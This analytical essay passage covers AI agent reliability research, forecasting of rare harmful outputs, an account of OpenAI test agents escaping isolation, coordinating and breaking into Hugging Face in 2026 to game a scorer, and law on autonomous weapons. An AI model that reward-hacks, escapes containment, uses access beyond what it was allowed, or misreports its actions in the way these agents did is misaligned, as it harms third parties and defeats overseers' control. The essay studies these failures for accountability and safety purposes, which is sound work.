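*Calibration* is high if an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is high if the agent reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The discrimination score is the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

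Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task's result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1, and agent B would score 0.64 if the company could run it often enough to measure *p* exactly.

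Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

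Each agent attempted every task five times. The tests also included five rewordings of the instructions, data in unfamiliar formats, and tools that failed at random about one time in five. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, then searched the records for rule violations, such as refunding a customer without checking their identity.

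### Did reliability keep pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

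Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference between these ranges looks smaller if we count failures instead. The most reliable agent fails 25% of its tasks, about 70% less than the least reliable agent, which fails 83%. Its reliability score is 0.13 short of perfect, compared with 0.31 for the least reliable, so the shortfall is 58% lower. In *New Paper*, a post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect agents to be perfectly reliable in three years, though they concede that this would happen if the trend continued in a straight line. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

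The measures that make up the overall score have also changed in different ways. Calibration has improved considerably, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA and has fallen in some of the newest models. The most accurate of the 15 agents is right 80% of the time but scores 0.54 for discrimination, which is barely better than guessing, so its confidence is little help in deciding which answers to check.

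Most agents handled faulty tools well but had more trouble with reworded instructions. One agent kept only 76% of its accuracy when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve the same task in more ways. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

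Their first version, released in February 2026 with 14 models, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. A mistake in the formula gave 0 to any task on which the five runs differed, so those figures were the share of tasks with the same result in all five runs. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Even these slightly overstate how predictable the next run is, because a few runs can agree by chance. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with equal probability, would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

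### Whose predictions count?

The lists of AI principles place predictability under safety or transparency, but Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability and safety as separate parts of reliability. The separation makes sense for an engineer, who has to know both whether an agent will fail and how much damage a failure would do. Researchers at Princeton University have offered the measures to NIST for its guidance on benchmarks.

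Their definition is narrower than the one Zhou and colleagues use, because it covers only the agent's own forecasts. Suppose agents A and B both report 90% confidence on every request. Both are perfectly calibrated, neither can tell its successes from its failures, and both get a Brier-based score of 0.91. The study would rate them as equally predictable, even though a clerk could predict agent A perfectly from the currency symbol. Only their consistency scores would differ.

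An agent can be consistent without being predictable, just as a hash function can be deterministic without being predictable. If an agent always fails on the same test requests but nobody can find out what those requests have in common, the company still can't predict whether it will fail on a new request.

The agents also reported their confidence only after they had finished. That confidence can help someone who reviews a draft before sending it, but it comes too late if the agent has already paid a refund. An agent that acts on its own needs a forecast before it acts, like the one the small program made for GPT-3, or a limit that holds whatever the agent does, such as a maximum refund.

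### The same prompt and a different answer

Some inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and the agents still behaved differently from one run to the next.

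They attribute this partly to how computers do arithmetic, citing 2025 work by He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

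A company that runs a language model processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. This can change the results of the calculation very slightly, usually with no effect on the text. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

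An answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment. An investigator could reproduce a failure of the ACAS Xu networks by running them again, but she may be unable to do this with a language model, even if she has the prompt and all the settings. She needs a record of what the agent wrote and did, which is a good reason to require logs even for systems that are deterministic in theory.

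Rounding does not explain all the variation in the study. Users cannot set the temperature on models that write out long reasoning before they answer, so those models' answers were still partly random. Many GAIA tasks also use live websites, which can change between runs.

### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is inconsistent. They split the error into two parts:

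error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

We can calculate the incoherence of the two refund agents by counting a correct refund as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Agent A's average on foreign-currency requests is 0, so its bias² on them is 1 and its variance is 0. Over all requests, its error is 0.1 and its incoherence is 0%. Agent B's average on every request is 0.9, so its bias² is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Its error is also 0.1, but its incoherence is 90%.

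Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more steps. The difficulty of the questions alone did not explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

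Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, although this trend was noisy.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. If the company runs agent B three times and goes with the majority, it gets 97.2% of requests right. Voting doesn't help agent A, which gives the same wrong answer each time, but an engineer can look for the cause and repair it. Hägele and colleagues found the same with o4-mini. Averaging over several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But voting works only if the company can compare the answers before the agent acts on any of them, so it can't prevent a mistaken deletion if the agent deletes files as it runs.

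Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at difficult tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond their evidence. They chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the models' training goals fitted those tasks. They acknowledge that systematic error could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong goal. The models they tested are also more than a year old. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026 takes many steps towards the same goal, so safety engineers have to prepare for systematic failures too.

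### Do models fail where people expect?

People often judge a colleague's limits by how hard a task looks, so they expect someone who can do long division to be able to add. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested whether this way of judging works for GPT and LLaMA models. The study compared how difficult people thought questions were with whether the models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or avoided answering.

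Question difficulty was a good predictor of whether models would succeed, but people made poor use of it when they had to spot wrong answers. Because the information was available, this was a failure of human prediction. The study suggested penalising errors on easy questions more heavily during training, and teaching models to decline questions beyond their abilities.

Those models are now several generations old, but difficulty still helps predict failure. In the Princeton study, all the models did worse on the harder levels of GAIA, and Qwen3 did worse on the questions it spent longer reasoning about. Neither study tested whether people have become better at noticing errors, so a clerk who sees a model solve a difficult tax problem may still not check its addition.

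### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 requests and gets no harmful answers. The developer can then use the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.3%. If customers send a million requests a day, almost 3,000 of the answers could still be harmful.

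Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they can find the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without seeing the model produce it. This probability is negligible for most requests and much higher for a few. The developer wants to know how high it will be for the worst request once there are many more requests.

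Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Jones and colleagues assume it keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. For 10,000 requests, the exponent is then 4.5, which is a chance of about 1 in 32,000. For 100,000 requests, it is about 3.4, or 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test instead of using two points.

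They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the versions of those models from before their final training. From 900 requests, they forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, they did so in 72% of cases. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

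This is useful evidence of how often a failure occurs, but only for failures that someone has already thought of. Engineers also need to see examples to foresee what kinds of failure can occur. They could tell a model to misbehave and study the result, but a model that swears on request may swear differently than it would by accident.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such shortcuts reproduce real rare behaviour. They generated a billion short answers from a small model, searched them for simple faults, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, and compared these genuine examples with those produced by various methods. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed from the genuine examples, and using more than about 100,000 runs hardly helped. Training the model on genuine examples worked better after about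 a million runs. However, if a fault occurs once in 100,000 answers, a million runs yield only about ten examples to train on. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reproduces rare behaviour faithfully with little compute, even for one-line faults that a text search can find. An agent's misbehaviour over hundreds of steps would be much harder to reproduce.

### When real use differs from the test

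All these forecasts assume that the test resembles real use. Jones and colleagues draw their test requests and their simulated deployment requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers do not learn from failure. A real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else, so the riskiest request in real use may be far riskier than forecast.

Faults in a test can also make agents look more or less capable than they are. When the Princeton researchers checked their setup for GAIA, they found that the correct answers were in a folder the agents could open, and that some agents had gone straight to websites that host the answers. A missing piece of software also made the agents fail every task that involved a certain kind of spreadsheet. The researchers corrected these faults for the final version, but a company that had relied on the earlier accuracy figures would have been misled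 about what the agents could do.

An engineer who uses a measured success rate for assurance needs a description of the tasks it was measured on, and has to keep checking that the real tasks still fit that description. For attribution, the same figures show what a company knew or could have known. Anyone who lets an agent pay refunds because it reports high confidence can now expect a court to ask why they trusted that confidence, since there is published evidence that it is often a poor guide.

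The two refund agents differ here as well. Suppose the company tests both in March, and the share of foreign-currency requests rises from 10% to 30% in August. If nobody diverts those requests, agent A's success rate will fall to 70%, and the company can work this out before the summer begins. It can't do the same for agent B. Agent B's mistakes may be random, in which case its rate will stay at 90%, or they may follow a pattern that nobody has found. If that pattern involves summer travel, the March figure will be wrong for August. A company that noticed the change in requests and did not test agent B again would have to explain why.

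## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

A test success rate is of little use if the agents do not take the test as intended. In July 2026, hundreds of agents tried to cheat on a test OpenAI was running to measure how well its models could hack. In the process, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find a security flaw in a program and write a working attack on it. OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August that it had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they were capable of, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Agents got online anyway from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

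OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's report emphasises that they were looking for the test's solutions online. Outside investigators read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked and found a somewhat different motive. According to Greenblatt's summary of their investigation (2026), agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many wrongly assumed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating.

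### What OpenAI had expected

The cheating itself was no surprise, because OpenAI had published work a decade earlier on this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI had also foreseen that agents might try to use the internet without permission, and had isolated them partly for that reason.

It even had a recent example, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An internal model, built to work for very long periods, was supposed to post the results of one task only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a gap in its isolation and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, but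 it had paused the model, added safeguards and restored limited access several weeks before.

The cooperation between agents was much less expected. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a dedicated tool, but these agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to know about one another. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, also wrote of being surprised in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

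Cooperation makes failure rates much harder to forecast. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. If they are isolated from one another, we should expect about one break-in. If the successful agent can tell the others, one discovery may lead to hundreds of break-ins. In July, one agent devised a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

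ExploitGym measures what a model can do when asked to hack, so its results could not have shown OpenAI that a model would hack a target it was never asked to hack. OpenAI created an evaluation of that tendency only after the incident. In preliminary experiments, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

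The misbehaviour followed a pattern. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the rest. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed the suspect tasks or watched those agents more closely, much as the travel company could divert refunds in foreign currencies.

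### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's report includes a chronology that makes the attack look less sudden.

| Date | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission, after two weeks of leaving one another messages. In unrelated work, others used strangers' Hugging Face accounts | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
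| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had taken control of | Staff took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | No response until an alert on 19 July |

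Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much it mattered. So the people who could have predicted more trouble could not have stopped the tests. This helps explain the failure but is a weak excuse, because a company decides who hears about an alert.

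OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that misled other agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The phrase recalls the "perfect storm" that helped to excuse Boonen in *Quoine*. But Boonen had never seen his program make such a trade, whereas OpenAI's staff had found agents in control of an internal service two days before restarting the tests. By then, the staff needed good grounds to believe that the agents could not get out again, whether or not they could predict an attack on Hugging Face. The fixes of 5 and 6 July did not provide those grounds.

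OpenAI could also have made better predictions from its own records. When it reviewed one of the model's training runs after the attack, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones had risen sharply. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Zhou and colleagues propose testing whether any diligent method would have predicted the harm, and under that test the admission would count heavily against the company. However, OpenAI refined its review when it already knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not check the claim.

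### Who answered to whom

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It made this public a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI then let in outsiders from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

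But a forum in Bovens's sense has to be able to choose its own questions, and OpenAI had agreed only to an investigation of how the agents behaved. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Nearly all the warnings came earlier. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not what OpenAI's staff had known or why they had restarted the tests, which matters more for accountability.

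Late disclosure is a separate complaint, unrelated to prediction because it concerns reporting something that had already happened. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May, but the company didn't describe the boards publicly until a security conference on 5 August.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. These measures were expensive, but OpenAI chose them itself, so they are not consequences in Bovens's sense.

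Public authorities can go further. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. A senator can question a company in public, but the FTC can also take it to court, so the FTC is closer to a complete forum.

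Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must also be accountable, because state attorneys general secured commitments about safety decisions when the company restructured. The decisions it lists are how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do after finding that agents were coordinating, and how soon to start again. Campaigners have an interest in reading such commitments broadly, but these are the right questions, and OpenAI's managers could answer all of them even if no one had predicted the attack.

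### What a safety case for training would have to predict

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce evidence of safety much earlier, with "structured safety documentation" before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an "aspirational north star" for now. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

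The requirement would apply during training, which matters because the model behind most of the July attack was never going to be released. A rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to a system's deployment. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

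The guidelines rely on containment, monitoring, and training that discourages misbehaviour. To argue that these are enough, a developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do by the end of the training run. A model in training keeps changing, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which stayed the same after Katz and colleagues had checked them. OpenAI recommends using saved versions of the model to attack its containment. This shows whether the containment holds against today's model, but someone still has to estimate how much more capable next month's model will be.

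This also weakens the usual way of making an unpredictable component safe, which is to contain it. An agent may search for gaps in its containment, whereas the lift that picks its floors at random does nothing to defeat its brake. Engineers then cannot predict how reliable the containment is without predicting how capable the agent is.

They would also need to know how quickly harm could follow a warning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. In July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's data and the first command an agent ran on its machines. An hour would have been fast enough if the monitor had noticed the leak, but a faster model might do harm sooner than that. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November,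 describes a new control that halts research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone must first decide to give that order.

So the safety case needs forecasts of the model's abilities, the kinds of misbehaviour that could occur, how often the monitors will miss them, and how much damage could follow, but not of what any one agent will do next.

The same documents would help an investigator, who could find out after an accident who accepted which risk and what objections they had heard. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a colleague must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, that each senior reviewer can veto the run, and that a named leader is responsible for the case and for the response to any incident. Agents' records have to be tamper-proof, and the company should publish what it learns from serious incidents. However, the reviewers with a veto are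 all OpenAI's own executives. A later proposal has a similar gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but leaves open who would enforce this.

### When a surprise becomes foreseeable

On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's rebuilt isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident did far less damage than the July one, but it was more foreseeable.

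Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Everything is foreseeable if the description is "an AI system misbehaves", but nothing is if it includes the message board, the scorer and the name of the victim. Under negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, and repeated incidents help to identify the kind by showing which features recur. Before May, OpenAI could foresee that its models would cheat, and after May it had reason to expect that they would use other people's accounts and systems to do so. Since July, no developer can plausibly claim that a break-in at another company is an unforeseeable result of testing persistent agents on tasks the agents cannot solve.

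OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about in early July and rebuilt its isolation after the attack, and both times agents found another gap. Past gaps do not show where the next one will be, but a company that expects another can take precautions that do not depend on knowing its location. It can stop a run at the first sign of trouble, or decline to release a model that often exceeds its instructions. In September, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had been less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and had gone ahead without asking permission. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before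 release.

A company that investigates its own incidents thoroughly can no longer claim to be surprised by similar ones, which may tempt it not to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants AI companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. If those investigations are published, competitors can't claim surprise either. Matthias treated prediction as something people need before anyone can hold them responsible, but at OpenAI, having to explain an incident produced much of the knowledge needed to predict another.

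## Autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated

OpenAI could stop its agents, keep their records and spend weeks working out what had happened. An army that sends out a weapon to find its own targets may recover neither the weapon nor its records, and a mistake may already have killed someone. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In 2024 an expert group began drafting elements of a possible agreement, so states had to decide whether to require predictability and where to put the requirement.

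### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, and explains why in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it compares sensor readings with a general description of a target, such as the shape or radar signature of a tank, and strikes when they match. The person who switched it on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

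The law of war already prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a weapon may fall under this ban because nobody understands it well enough. For example, if users cannot predict what a weapon that keeps learning after activation will do, they cannot control its effects, and it may be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC would therefore prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would also prohibit those that target people directly, and would restrict all others.

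The restrictions follow from a commander's duty to judge, before an attack, whether it is lawful. A soldier with a rifle judges one shot at a time, but according to the ICRC, a commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active. The commander can do this only if he first limits the number of possible outcomes.

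The ICRC leaves accountability outside the paper's scope, along with ethics, policing and proliferation. It says commanders remain accountable for their decisions, but its case for the ban does not depend on who would be held responsible. Civilians are entitled to protection from an indiscriminate weapon even if an officer is willing to stand trial for using it.

Many governments agree with the ICRC about the ban. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that most of the states that called for a treaty at a UN meeting in May 2025 wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems.

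### Understanding a weapon and foreseeing its effects

The ICRC's formula covers both how a weapon functions and what effects it has, and the effects can be unpredictable even when the functioning is well understood. Mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are an example. An anti-personnel mine simply explodes when somebody steps on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who that will be or when. It could be an enemy soldier the next day or a farmer's child ten years later.

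Warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, usually with an operator who can intervene. Suppose a neural network that nobody could explain controlled such a gun. If the gun could fire only over empty sea, at objects approaching the ship faster than any airliner, the captain could still say what it might hit.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, likewise separates predictability from understandability in its work on military AI. The gun's effects are easier to foresee than the mine's, even though the mine is easier to understand. A ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated would therefore protect civilians more reliably than a ban on weapons whose software nobody can explain. Understanding still matters when conditions change. A crew that knows only that its gun has never fired at passing airliners cannot be sure that it won't fire at a new kind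 of business jet.

### The draft of December 2025

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals in a draft that he revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It never uses the word "predictable". Because the prohibition depends on the circumstances, a weapon that is lawful to use at sea could be unlawful to use in a town.

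The draft also says states should ensure that "those responsible for" the weapons' use can adequately anticipate and control their effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It does not require that the enemy be able to anticipate the effects, since a commander has good reason to be unpredictable to an adversary. The weapon must not significantly change the limits of its own mission, for example by learning in the field, unless a human intervenes.

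Another part of the draft covers legal reviews, testing and training. The last part, on responsibility, keeps states and individuals accountable because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and it requires states to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful.

The separation is not complete, because under the part on responsibility states should also teach personnel what the weapon can and cannot do, both to promote accountability and to prevent unintended attacks. An operator who has had this training can hardly claim afterwards not to have known the weapon's limits. But the draft does not require the weapon to keep a record, so after a bad strike an investigator might be unable to tell whether the operator had entered the wrong area or the software had misidentified a bus as a tank.

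The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this training because it sees understanding a weapon as a key part of human control, and human control as a condition of accountability. Its reasoning resembles the argument for a responsibility gap and has the same weakness, since we can blame an officer for launching a weapon he does not understand.

The officer would be harder to convict of deliberately attacking civilians if he did not mean to hit them. If states made the draft's ban binding, this safety rule would provide a basis for holding him accountable, because using a weapon with unforeseeable effects would itself break it. An investigator would have to show that he had no good grounds for predicting the weapon's effects, but not that he had foreseen the deaths.

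### The same drones on two missions

Limits on a mission can make its effects foreseeable without making the software any more predictable. Suppose an army has drones that look for enemy vehicles and dive into them. The drones recognise the vehicles with a neural network, and nobody can explain how it does so. In tests, the network mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and nobody could find a pattern in the errors.

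| | Wide mission | Narrow mission |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Any military vehicle | Air-defence vehicles only |
| Area | A whole province | 20 square kilometres of desert with one road |
| Duration | Three days | 30 minutes |
| Strikes allowed | 40 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles the drones are likely to meet | 500 | 3 |
| Civilian vehicles they are likely to hit | 10 | None, with about a 6% chance of one |

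On either mission, the commander cannot predict how the network will classify a particular car. On the wide mission, he can expect about ten mistaken strikes, and he does not know whether they will hit empty vans or school buses. On the narrow mission, he can expect at most one mistake, and he can find out beforehand who uses the road and launch at a time when no school bus is due.

The time limit also gives the situation less time to change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes. For this reason, the ICRC would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

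These limits have to work independently of the network, like the brake on the lift that picks its floors at random. A separate timer should disable the warhead, and engineers need to know how accurately the drone can determine its position when the enemy jams its navigation. The 6% could also be far too low if farmers in that desert drive mostly water tankers and the tests included none.

The December draft might allow the narrow mission, since it requires only that people can "adequately" anticipate the effects. The ICRC is stricter. It wants every possible strike to be lawful and would confine these weapons to places without civilians, so the commander would have to close the road first or wait until it was empty.

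Taddeo and colleagues recommend adapting a principle from safety engineering for national security, that people should make a risk as low as reasonably practical. By this principle, the army should close the road for half an hour if doing so has few drawbacks, even if 6% seemed acceptable. But a risk can be as low as practical and still be too high, so there also has to be a limit on what is acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues would make this limit stricter for more serious decisions.

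They would also have governments set standards for teams of people and machines, not just for the machines, and audit those teams. This matters in the drone example because the network's error rate is 2% on both missions, but the number of people at risk depends on the commander's orders.

### Adding "predictable" and taking it out again

In July 2026, the chair circulated a new draft that kept the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, listed alongside testing and training. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both the ban and the new requirements, which it saw as putting the rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

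According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic, unofficial transcript of the final session, states supported the new words for different reasons. Mexico thought the words would provide a basis for human control and accountability. Peru wanted them because they would help ensure compliance with the law of war. Ukraine called the requirement common sense, since any responsible user wants a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

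Other states asked how predictable a weapon would have to be. Australia and Singapore wanted to insert "adequately" or "sufficiently". Either word would have made the text easier to accept, but an engineer still could not have worked out from it whether a 2% error rate was good enough.

The United Kingdom had doubts about the term "traceable", which it said usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not to finding the person accountable for it. The distinction is correct, though an investigator usually has to reconstruct the data and logic before finding that person.

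On Thursday 3 September, the chair kept the disputed terms in his revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in the law of war. Delegates adopted the final report without those terms early on Saturday, though it is dated Friday 4 September because they had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists all four terms among the deletions, along with references to design, development and ethics. It blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

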